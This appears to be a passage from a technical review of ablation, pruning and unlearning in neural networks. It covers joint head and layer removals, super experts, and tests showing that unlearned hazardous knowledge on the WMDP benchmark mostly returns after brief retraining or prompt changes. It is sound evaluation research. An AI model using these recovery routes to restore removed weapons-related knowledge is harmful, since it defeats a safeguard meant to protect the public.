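Jain and colleagues also removed larger groups of heads. For the six heads they ranked highest, the joint effect was 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their individual effects, depending on the persona. For the top ten, it was 0.96 times the sum for warmth, 1.27 for conflict avoidance and 1.48 for approval-seeking. The warmth ratio is probably close to 1 because opposing interactions cancel. If the ten heads include the six, removing the other four as well raised the joint effect for warmth by 0.064, more than the 0.040 sum of their individual effects.

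None of these removals came close to making the model fail. Even removing the top ten heads had less than 5% of the effect of removing a whole layer. A change in predictions could also be an improvement if the original answer was sycophantic.

### Neurons in medical models

Shreyas and colleagues used a milder intervention than ablation. They set all of a neuron's output weights to their average size but kept the signs, so the neuron still contributed but its weights no longer differed in size. They then measured the margin between the right option and the strongest wrong one on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They called a neuron an "anchor" if altering it lowered the margin clearly more than altering random neurons did. The six medically trained models had between 38 and 66 anchors each.

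They then altered the top anchors together, in groups of up to 32. Altering the largest groups lowered the margin by 9% to 13% and accuracy by 5.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The results don't include the summed harm from altering each anchor in these groups alone, so the interactions are unknown.

The effects of altering anchors may be super-additive in MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Altering its top anchor lowered the margin by 0.036, and altering the top 32 together lowered it by 1.690, or 47 times as much. If no anchor does more harm alone than the top one, the 32 single harms add up to at most 1.15, and the joint effect is super-additive. But some anchors probably do more harm, because in a separate test MedGemma's 66 anchors lowered the margin by an average of 0.0335 each, nearly as much as the top anchor did here. In the other five models, altering 32 anchors did between 4 and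 13 times as much harm as altering the first, which could mean that the effects overlap or that the lower-ranked anchors are weaker.

Results also depended heavily on the test questions. In AlphaMed-8B, replacing the activations of all 64 anchors with their averages lowered accuracy on MedQA from 71.3% to 42.9%, but didn't lower it on two other medical benchmarks. This test had no comparison with random groups of neurons, so part of the drop on MedQA could come from the replacement itself.

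### Estimating many effects from group removals

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Vijay Erramilli describes a way to estimate many effects at once by changing several components together and repeating this with different groups. The measurements take the form

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w.$$

Each row of A records which components one intervention changed and by how much. The list x contains the unknown effects, ỹ contains the measured changes in the output, and w contains everything the formula leaves out, including interactions and noise. With enough different groups, a researcher can solve for x.

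This takes fewer measurements when only a few components matter. Erramilli trained a small transformer for the purpose and divided it into 32 parts by layer and token position. Four of them accounted for 98.4% of the squared effects. Twelve group interventions were enough to predict the results of new ones with an R² of 0.935, where 1 is perfect. A method that didn't assume that only a few effects were large needed 32 interventions to do as well.

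To include interactions, the researcher adds a column to A for every pair, equal to the product of the two components' entries. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this raises the number of unknowns from 144 to 10,440. The groups also have to be varied enough, because if two pairs always appear in the same groups, researchers can't tell which pair is responsible. Erramilli therefore recommends starting with the additive formula, testing it on interventions left out of the fit, and adding pairs only if they reduce the error on those interventions.

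He applied this to two language models. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive formula with a correction for scale predicted held-out responses with an R² of 0.983, and adding pairwise interactions gave no detectable improvement. In GPT-2 small, predictions did need an interaction. He tested three pairs of head groups, and the interaction between the name movers and negative name movers improved predictions most. This fits the earlier finding that removing the name movers changes the strongest negative head's effect far more than any backup head's.

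The Qwen result is good evidence that additive predictions can work for a real behaviour, but weak evidence against rare lethal pairs. If each intervention removes a random tenth of the components, any given pair is removed together in only about one intervention in a hundred, so a single pair with a large joint effect might barely lower the R². Similarly, the planted pairs in Tomaszewski's networks barely affected the average error.

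### How large a screen would need to be

The yeast screens give a rough idea of how many pairs a test needs. In the early large screen, about 0.6% of pairs were synthetically sick or lethal. If network components had the same rate, a random sample of 20 pairs would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one such pair. A sample of 227, the number in the second refusal test, would have about a 74% chance, and a 95% chance would require about 500 pairs. Finding none in the smaller samples would therefore be unsurprising even if such pairs were as common in networks as in yeast.

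Those calculations assume random pairs, but these studies mostly used top-ranked components. Ranking components by their effect in the intact model tends to exclude dormant backups. It also tends to select components that have related functions, so overlap may be more common among them than elsewhere in the network. The two biases may not cancel, so the results can't simply be adjusted to give a rate for the whole model.

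Even a complete screen of pairs would miss larger sets, such as the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. But at the speed Gong and colleagues reported, testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small would take only minutes. Repeating this on several tasks, using more than one replacement value and measuring the margin, would give a base rate of interaction between pairs of heads in one model, without selecting any heads in advance.

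## Pruning studies: removing more and more heads, layers or experts

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Researchers rank the components by some measure of importance, remove more and more of them, starting with the lowest-ranked, and plot performance at each step. They often compare this with removing the same number of components at random.

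Pruning studies remove much larger sets of parts than pairwise tests do, but they test very few of the possible sets. Each step usually adds to the set already removed, so removing GPT-2 small's 144 heads in ranked order tests at most 144 of about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Many of the resulting performance curves stay flat at first and then drop suddenly. A synthetically lethal set would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

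### Four causes of a sudden drop

The first possible cause is that backups run out. If ten components can each do the same job, removing nine does no harm, but removing the tenth leaves none to do it. Another is that pruning in ranked order reaches a critical component, such as one containing a super weight, and removing that component alone would wreck the model. Pruning may also cut the last path from the input to the output. Finally, accuracy can stay level while the margin steadily falls, as in the earlier threshold example.

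| Cause | Accuracy | Loss | Test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups run out | Flat, then drops | Flat, then jumps at the same point | Restoring any one backup restores performance, and removing that one alone does no harm |
| Critical component | Drops in one step | Jumps in the same step | Removing that component alone causes the same drop |
| Severed path | Drops to chance | Jumps to the level of guessing and stays there | Changing the input no longer changes the output |
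| Accuracy threshold | Flat, then drops | Rises steadily | The margin shrinks steadily |

Plotting loss next to accuracy can therefore reveal a threshold, but it can't distinguish between the other three causes. A gentle bend in the loss also means little, since loss can bend even when the removals' effects on the margin add up. And a curve averaged over many random orders may look smooth even if the curve for each order jumps, because the jumps come at different points.

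### Networks with and without a bypass

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted parts of two image-recognition networks. The first was a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. The second was a residual network with 54 modules, each of which adds its result to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. Deleting one module usually made no noticeable difference, and deleting more at random raised the error smoothly.

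They explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can go through each module or around it, so a network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one module halves that number, and deleting ten of the 54 still leaves 2⁴⁴. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are averaged. But the paths are all built from the same modules, so they are not 2⁴⁴ separate backups. The smooth curve is better evidence that small random groups of modules are rarely critical.

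Pruning individual weights can cut every path through a network even when most of the network is left. This failure, called layer-collapse, occurs when a method removes all the weights in one layer while weights remain in others. The network then can't be trained, and the accuracy it can reach drops suddenly. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied layer-collapse, mainly in networks pruned before training, in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*.

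Their explanation starts from a common way of scoring a weight θ:

$$S(\theta) = \theta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}$$

where R is a function of the network's output, such as the loss. For a simple network of fully connected layers with certain nonlinear functions, they proved that the scores in every layer add up to the same total C. A layer with N weights therefore has an average score of C/N. If one layer has a million weights and another has ten thousand, the average score in the larger layer is a hundredth of that in the smaller one. A single ranking of all the weights puts most of the larger layer at the bottom, and heavy pruning can remove it entirely.

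Scoring the weights again after each round prevents this. Each layer's scores still add up to the same total, so the fewer weights a layer has left, the higher their average score. Tanaka and colleagues proved that repeated scoring avoids layer-collapse if the scores are always positive. The remaining weights become more important as others in the layer are removed, much as a backup does when the part it backs up is removed.

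In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every head and MLP, so removing all the components in one layer doesn't disconnect the output from the input. But only attention heads carry information between tokens, so removing enough of them can cut the output off from part of the input.

### Attention heads, one at a time and together

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a transformer that translates English into French. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the English sentence, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and four of those eight removals raised it.

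They then ranked all of each model's heads by a gradient score and removed them in steps of 10%. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and about 40% from a BERT model they had trained to classify pairs of sentences, with no noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

The effects of single removals barely predict this. The intact translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. The score changes from removing each of the 96 encoder heads separately sum to a net gain of about 2.6 points, and the harmful changes among them sum to a loss of about 2.6. But with 80% of the encoder heads removed, the model scored only about 30, a loss of roughly 6 points. That is more than the single losses could add up to for any choice of heads, so the joint harm is super-additive in BLEU. This doesn't prove that the heads are backups, because BLEU depends on which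 words the model chooses, and a smaller margin between the chosen word and the alternatives has no effect until the choice changes.

The heads that carry information from the English sentence to the French one were much more sensitive to removal. Translation failed once Michel and colleagues had removed more than 60% of them. Removing all but the best head in the last such layer lowered the translation score by 13.56 points. These heads are the decoder's only source of information about the English sentence, so this is the closest result to a severed path, although part of the path remained.

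The spare heads also seem to develop during training. During the first two passes through the training data, a smaller translation model's performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

### Whole layers of language models

Removing whole layers from language models produces some of the clearest sudden drops. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each number of layers to remove, they chose the block of consecutive layers whose output was closest in angle to its input, since a block that barely changes the residual stream should be the easiest to do without. Most of these blocks were late in the network.

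They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell to chance when 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Without retraining, the loss on ordinary web text also rose fairly sharply to the level of guessing at about the same points. An accuracy threshold alone therefore can't explain the collapse of these models.

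How many layers can be removed before performance drops also depends on the task. Any amount of pruning harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Layers that look dispensable on MMLU may therefore matter for other tasks.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, measured the margin on multiple-choice questions. They removed layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time, each time choosing the layer that changed the stream least. The average margin at the output shrank until it became negative, and then stayed negative. Accuracy can remain high while the margin shrinks, so a threshold explains at least part of the flat stretch.

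Shi and colleagues also estimated the margin at every depth by converting the residual stream at each layer to logits, as the model does after its final layer. In the intact Llama3-8B, the average margin was negative until layer 18 of 32 and positive afterwards. Removing the later layers did little harm, but the model collapsed when pruning reached the earlier ones. They conclude that the earlier layers do essential preparation for the answer.

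The pruning curve alone is weak support for that conclusion, because the method removed the later layers first. The model had already lost many layers before it lost an early one, so the early layers could be critical in themselves or only once the later ones are gone. Removing a single layer from the full model helps separate these possibilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag was 47.4% without layer 17 but 71.9% without layer 19, so layer 17 matters even when the rest of the model is present.

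Layers 18 and 19 are a better candidate for a joint effect. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 91.2% without layer 18, 93.1% without layer 19 and 80.4% without both. Even if the intact model answered every question correctly, the two single-layer drops would add up to 15.7 points, while the joint drop would be 19.6. A lower starting accuracy would make the excess larger. By the same argument, the other two neighbouring pairs tested, layers 16 and 17 and layers 17 and 18, are also super-additive on this task. However, accuracy only counts right answers, and the changes in the corresponding margins might still be additive.

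Across the three models that Shi and colleagues tested, a later change from negative to positive margin correlated with earlier collapse (−0.96). Three models are too few to establish a general rule, even with several tasks per model. The margin at an intermediate layer is also hard to interpret, because an early layer may represent the answer in a form that the final conversion can't use.

### Super experts

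In a mixture-of-experts model, pruning can remove thousands of experts before it reaches one that the whole model depends on. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few such experts in every model they studied. They identified these experts by the extreme values in their outputs, and removed each one by skipping it whenever the router selected it.

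| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity before and after | Average benchmark score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70, 59.86 | 70.2, 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31, 10.75 | 60.3, 43.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84, 6.23 | 67.8, 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33, 5.18 | 75.6, 1.8 |

Removing the same number of random experts had almost no effect. DeepSeek-R1's scores are not comparable with those of the other three models because its tests were harder.

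In Mixtral, removing one expert is enough to cause the damage, so that expert is a single point of failure rather than part of a synthetically lethal set. In Qwen3, the three super experts are in consecutive layers, and each adds to the massive activations that later layers rely on. The scores above come from removing all three together, so we can't tell from them whether one removal would do most of the harm or whether the three partly compensate for one another. After the joint removal, the first token lost about 90% of the attention it normally receives as an attention sink.

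Perplexity greatly understates the damage to reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, the loss rose by only 0.44, but the score on Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. Su and colleagues found that nearly all the replies they examined repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Perplexity probably misses this damage partly because researchers measure it on text that someone else wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, which can accumulate over a long solution.

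Super experts also make random removal harder to interpret. Removing three random experts from Qwen3 will almost never hit a super expert, but removing a random 10% of all experts has a 27% chance of hitting at least one. Two random runs of the same size could therefore give very different results. If a ranking wrongly places a super expert near the bottom, pruning by that ranking would cause a sudden early drop in performance that has nothing to do with losing backups.

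### Measuring importance again after each removal

Most pruning methods rank every component in the intact model, so they may remove both a head and its backup. A ranking that changes as heads disappear should keep the backup. In the first version of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the head with the least effect on the logits, measuring the remaining heads again, and repeating. They compared this with a fixed ranking that used the same measure on the intact model. The table gives perplexities for GPT-2 small, which started at 47.9:

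| Share of heads removed | Random order | Gradient ranking | Fixed ranking by single removals | Ranking updated after each removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 89 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 50% | 373 | 201 | 113 | 81 |
| 60% | 417 | 568 | 149 | 105 |
| 70% | 538 | 23,155 | 353 | 172 |

The updated ranking did better once 20% of the heads were removed, and its advantage grew as more were removed. With half the heads gone, loss rose by 0.53 under the updated ranking, compared with 0.86 under the fixed one. Both rankings use the same measure of importance, so the difference comes from updating it.

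This shows that a head's importance depends on which others are present, but not that the method kept backup heads. Updating the ranking would also help with heads that work in series. Once one head in a chain is gone, the others contribute less, so an updated ranking can remove them with little loss and keep more useful heads instead. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the heads that the updated ranking kept had become more important or the ones it removed had become less important.

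The benefit varied by model. With 70% of heads removed, updating lowered perplexity from 1,341 to 240 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 91 to 52 in GPT-2 large, but raised it slightly in Pythia-1.4B, from 66 to 73. The gain doesn't simply increase with model size, since Pythia-1.4B is larger than GPT-2 large.

The table also shows that a sudden drop in performance can depend on the order of removal. Going from 60% to 70% of heads removed raised the loss by 3.7 under the gradient ranking, but by only 0.5 under the updated ranking. GPT-2 small can therefore lose 70% of its heads without a comparable jump, depending on which heads are removed. The jump under the gradient ranking could come from removing a critical head or the last of several backups, and the curve doesn't show which.

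Pruning more heads can reverse some of the damage from earlier pruning. When Gong and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small's heads in order of output size, perplexity reached 4,884 with 30% removed, then fell to 164 with 40% removed. The larger set contains the smaller one, so removing the extra heads undid most of the harm, as in synthetic rescue. The researchers report that such dips recur between runs but offer no mechanism. Stopping at 30% would have made the model seem much less tolerant of head removal.

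### When random removal does more harm

A ranking can also miss the components that matter. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, removed heads from a 324-head version of Geneformer, ranking them by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. He then tested how well the model's attention predicted which genes would change after an experimenter suppressed a given gene. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance, and 1 is perfect.

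The intact model scored 0.704. Removing the top five, ten, 20 or 50 heads had no statistically significant effect, and with 50 removed the score was still 0.701. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. That drop was statistically significant, but at only 0.007 it left the model far from failing.

Kendiukhov calls this distributed redundancy, meaning that many parts of the network carry the same information. But the position of the removed heads may explain the result instead. The intact score of 0.704 matches the one he reports for attention in layer 13 of 18. If he also used that layer's attention to score the damaged models, removing anything after it could not have changed the score. Removing every head in layer 14 did leave the score exactly the same, as did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, which come after layer 13's attention. The heads that best match known gene regulation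 tend to be in late layers, while a random choice would include more early ones.

The top-ranked heads were active, since removing them changed the model's final logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The absence of harm is therefore specific to this prediction and is weak evidence that other heads replaced the removed ones.

### How far retraining restores performance

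After removing layers, Gromov and colleagues briefly retrained the models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, adjusting only small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. This restored most of the models' ability to predict text. After retraining, the loss rose slowly and in proportion to the number of layers removed, with no jump. In Llama-2-70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

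Accuracy on MMLU recovered much less. Retraining helped the models stay near their original accuracy and moved the sudden drop slightly later, but didn't prevent it. A retrained model could therefore predict web text almost as well as before while answering MMLU questions at chance level.

An accuracy threshold would produce the pattern seen in the retrained models, a steady loss with a sudden drop in accuracy. But retraining on web text may also have restored general fluency without restoring the ability to answer MMLU questions. The average loss can't separate these explanations, because only a small share of the words in ordinary text may depend on that ability. Measuring the margin between the right answer and the best wrong answer on the MMLU questions would be more informative.

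Shi and colleagues did measure the margin after retraining Llama3-8B. With 12 of the 32 layers removed, retraining partly restored the positive margin. With 13 or 14 removed, it raised the margin but not above zero. They conclude that retraining can't replace the missing depth. But they trained for only three passes through their data, and a longer run might have restored the margin.

Layer-collapse, the removal of every weight in a layer, sets a firmer limit on recovery. If the network has no bypass around that layer and the weights can't be put back, no signal from the input reaches the output, and training the remaining weights can't restore the connection.

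## Tests of whether unlearned hazardous knowledge comes back

A network that has lost a whole layer may be beyond repair, but unlearning leaves a model's connections in place, so someone with enough data and computing power could teach an unlearned model anything it used to know. Safety depends on how much training this takes. A model that has really lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject can relearn it only from material that contains that knowledge, so if a little training on other material brings the knowledge back, it was still in the weights.

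### What unlearning does to a model

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a passage, which makes the passage more probable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on text about the unwanted subject instead. The loss has no upper limit, so the training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing anything like the text. This can damage everything else the model does, so researchers often add ordinary training on harmless text. They call the combination gradient difference:

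$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets how strongly the training protects the model's other knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the residual stream partway through the model. Researchers choose a layer and a fixed random vector. They then train the model so that text on the unwanted subject pushes the stream at that layer towards the vector, while harmless text leaves the stream as it was. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, use a version with the loss

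$$L = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_f) - (h_0(x_f) + c\,u) \rVert^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is unwanted text, $x_r$ is harmless text, $h$ is the stream in the model under training and $h_0$ is the stream in the original. The vector $u$ has length 1, and $c$ sets the size of the push. In their account, the added vector floods the stream and makes it hard for the model to use what it knows.

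### What WMDP measures

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the unlearning method RMU. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each has four choices, so guessing scores about 25%. After successful unlearning, a model should score close to 25% on WMDP and as well as before on a general test such as MMLU.

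Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B show why both scores are necessary:

| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 44.2% | 66.3% |
| After RMU | 32.9% | 25.9% | 64.3% |
| After gradient ascent | 24.7% | 26.6% | 26.9% |

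Gradient ascent ruined the model's general accuracy, as measured by MMLU, while RMU lowered it by only two points. Gradient ascent looks like the better method only when the biology questions are considered alone.

An overall MMLU score can still hide damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The model answered 58 of MMLU's 100 computer security questions correctly after RMU, and between 79 and 82 after three methods that barely changed it.

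RMU also works with vectors that aren't random. In Zephyr-7B, another open model, Dang and colleagues lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random vector, to 28.2% with a direction associated with truthfulness, and to 26.5% with one that points from negative to positive sentiment. The truthfulness direction also raised the score on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. So the choice of vector affects the model's other behaviour but makes little difference to the WMDP score. The method doesn't require researchers to find where the model stores its hazardous knowledge.

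### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model and measure how much of the lost ability returns. Suppose a model scores 70% on a subject, 30% after unlearning, and 65% after the brief training. The knowledge may still have been in the weights after unlearning, or the training may have taught it again. The speed of the recovery can't show which happened without a comparison, because nobody knows in advance how long it would take to teach the subject to a model that lacked the knowledge.

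For comparison, researchers can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model still scores near 25%, the training can't have taught much. They can also keep the tested facts out of the training data, so that any return of those facts has to come from the weights.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided a set of facts into two groups, made a model unlearn both, retrained it on one group and tested it on the other. This test works only if the facts are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. WMDP doesn't meet this condition, because some of its questions depend on the same piece of information and others test skills. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered it to reduce the overlap.

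They also defined what complete removal would mean. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights shouldn't depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and not for an interaction. Researchers can't calculate this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it from accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. High accuracy shows that the information was still there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it has gone, because another way of retraining might bring back more.

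### What the held-out facts showed

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were the years of 20th-century events and the answers to MMLU questions and the filtered WMDP questions. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

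This rate overstates the recovery somewhat, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions, a model that has lost all the knowledge would still reach a rate of 42% by guessing. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 53%, which recovers about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing. The scores also come from two runs with 157 held-out questions each, so their margin of error is up to 5.5 points. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge came back.

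Deeb and Roger invented people and gave them random birth years so they could compare against a model that never knew the facts. After training on some of these birth years, that model scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, which is close to guessing, so learning some birth years hardly helps with others.

But the unlearning results were different for these invented birth years. After Deeb and Roger taught them to a model and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are more superficial and easier to remove, and they warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The cleanest control therefore uses facts unlike the hazardous knowledge in a finished model, which comes from its original training. The evidence about that kind of knowledge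 depends on the assumption that the facts are independent, which is easier to accept for dates than for science questions.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birth years until the model got 98% right. They then made it unlearn some of the birth years by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those years and was 82% on the ones they wanted to keep. The first half had not changed during unlearning, so it still contained the facts. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birth years back to 83%.

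The test could still miss hidden knowledge in some models. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on some facts might leave the others blocked if unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the network.

### Recovery after training on other subjects

Retraining a model on one subject and testing it on another makes it less likely that the retraining taught the model the answers. For their MMLU test, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects into ten categories with little overlap and made the model unlearn five. They then retrained it on four of those five and tested it on the fifth. The recovery rate was again above 88%, so knowledge returned in a category that the retraining hadn't covered. However, these were general test subjects, and some questions may draw on knowledge common to several categories.

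In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested models for hazardous knowledge after unlearning with RMU and another method, LLMU. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance. Unrelated data can't teach the hazardous facts, so this is strong evidence that the unlearned models still contained most of them.

Doshi and Stickland also found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold without any retraining. Such a rise is possible only from a score below 10%. On four-choice questions like WMDP's, a model that had merely forgotten the subject would guess and score about 25%. A score far below that suggests that the model wasn't giving valid answers or was avoiding the right ones.

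### How much returned in the TRIAGE tests

Ataee and Triantafillou tested relearning in 44 unlearned models, made by applying 11 of their 12 methods to each of the four models. They gave each one the same brief retraining, then averaged its change in accuracy over WMDP's biology and cyber questions. Sixteen of the 44 gained more than five percentage points.

Among the RMU models, Zephyr-7B gained the most from retraining. RMU had lowered its average score from about 55% to 26%, close to chance. Retraining raised it by 27.8 points, to within half a point of the original. Deeb and Roger had also retrained a Zephyr-7B model that RMU's inventors had released, and it too regained most of its lost accuracy.

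In Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% in biology and 44.2% in cyber, the results were:

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | Cyber after unlearning | Cyber after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 25.9% | 44.1% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 25.6% | 44.2% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 27.6% | 42.9% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 27.3% | 42.5% |
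| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 39.3% | 45.3% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU. NPO, SimNPO and DPO make the unwanted text less probable, as gradient ascent does, but they use loss functions adapted from methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another.

The size of the gain is a poor measure of how well a method resists retraining, because a model can only regain what it has lost. The DPO model gained 5.9 points on average and the RMU model 27.4, but DPO had removed very little. The DPO model regained all of what it had lost, the RMU model 99%, and the NPO and SimNPO models about 95%.

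Unlearning also failed in the 28 models that gained five points or less. Nineteen had lost about three points or less on the hazardous questions, including ten of the 11 versions of Qwen3-32B. Another eight had lost at least 14 points of general accuracy. The remaining model, a DPO version of Llama-3.2-3B, regained 5.0 of the 5.6 points it had lost. Every model that lost more than five points on the hazardous questions and kept most of its general accuracy regained at least 70% of the loss.

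Two of the damaged models come closest to an exception, although neither was a working language model. Gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered Llama-3.2-3B's hazardous scores almost to chance, and retraining then changed those scores by only +3.7 and −0.7 points. But general accuracy had also fallen from 54.5% to about 40%, and the perplexity of both models on Wikipedia text had risen about 10,000-fold.

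Ataee and Triantafillou retrained the models on a small part of the text used for unlearning, and they report no comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning from that text. The models that unlearning had barely changed provide a partial check. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B got 30% of the biology questions and 56% of the cyber questions wrong, so these models still had plenty of room to improve. If many of the answers could be learned from the retraining text, they should have improved too, but they gained at most 0.6 points. The questions they missed may have been harder to learn, so this is a weaker control than a model without the knowledge. Even so, new learning is unlikely to explain gains of 27 points that stop almost exactly at the original score.

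Retraining also restored Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on neighbouring subjects to its level before RMU. RMU had lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.0% on harmless biology questions and from 75% to 50% on computer security questions, though both samples were small.

### Repairing a wrecked model

Gradient ascent had lowered Zephyr-7B's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, nearly the level of guessing. Retraining raised general accuracy to 54.5%, and the average score on hazardous questions rose by 16.5 points, to about 41%. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than specifically restored the targeted knowledge.

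The results fit that reading, since the model regained 83% of its lost general accuracy but only 55% of its lost accuracy on hazardous questions. If only WMDP had been measured, the gain would have looked like the return of specific knowledge, so a relearning test also needs to measure general accuracy before and after retraining. The distinction matters less for safety, because either way the model could again answer many of the hazardous questions.

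Gradient difference damaged Zephyr-7B to a similar degree, but the same retraining raised its hazardous-knowledge score by only 0.3 points. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the questions they wanted to preserve fell to 25%, yet retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of historical dates. A collapsed model that doesn't recover in one test may therefore still contain the knowledge, and longer or different retraining could bring it back.

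### Changes in the weights and later recovery

TRIAGE also measures what unlearning did inside the model. For each weight $\theta_i$ in the attention heads and MLPs, Ataee and Triantafillou calculate how strongly the loss on a set of texts C responds to small changes in that weight:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

They collect these values into one long vector and compare the original model with the unlearned one:

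$$\Delta(C) = 100\% \times \frac{\lVert F_{\text{original}}(C) - F_{\text{unlearned}}(C) \rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{original}}(C) \rVert}$$

They do this for hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia text. If unlearning affected only its target, the change would be large for the hazardous text and small for the other two.

None of the methods came close to this in Llama-3.1-8B. Among those that changed the model noticeably, only RMU had a larger effect on the hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, and the difference was small (7.05% against 6.04%). Its effect on Wikipedia text was 0.24%. DPO had an effect of 7.60% on the hazardous text and 17.82% on the harmless text from the same field.

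Across the 11 methods retested in this model, a larger change on the hazardous text tended to go with a larger recovery (rank correlation 0.65). This correlation is less informative than it looks, because three of the methods had barely changed the model and so had removed almost nothing that could return. Among the five methods that lowered the hazardous scores without severely damaging the model, the Pearson correlation is about −0.4, though five cases are too few to establish a trend. The amount of accuracy a model had lost predicts its recovery much better.

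### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A score near 25% doesn't show that a model has forgotten the subject. Llama-3.1-8B answered 314 of 1,273 biology questions and 528 of 1,987 cyber questions correctly after gradient ascent, and got exactly the same totals after gradient difference. The most likely reason is that both unlearned models chose the same letter for every question, and such answers don't show what the weights still contain.

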